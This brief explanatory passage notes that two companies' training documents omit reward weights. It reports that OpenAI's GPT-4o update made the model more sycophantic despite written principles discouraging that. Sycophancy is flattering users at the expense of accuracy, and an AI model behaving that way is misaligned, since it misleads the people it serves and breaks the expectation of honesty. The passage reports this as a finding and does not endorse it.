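Neither company's document gives the weights of the rewards used in training. OpenAI already had written principles that discouraged sycophancy, but its GPT-4o update still made the model more sycophantic.
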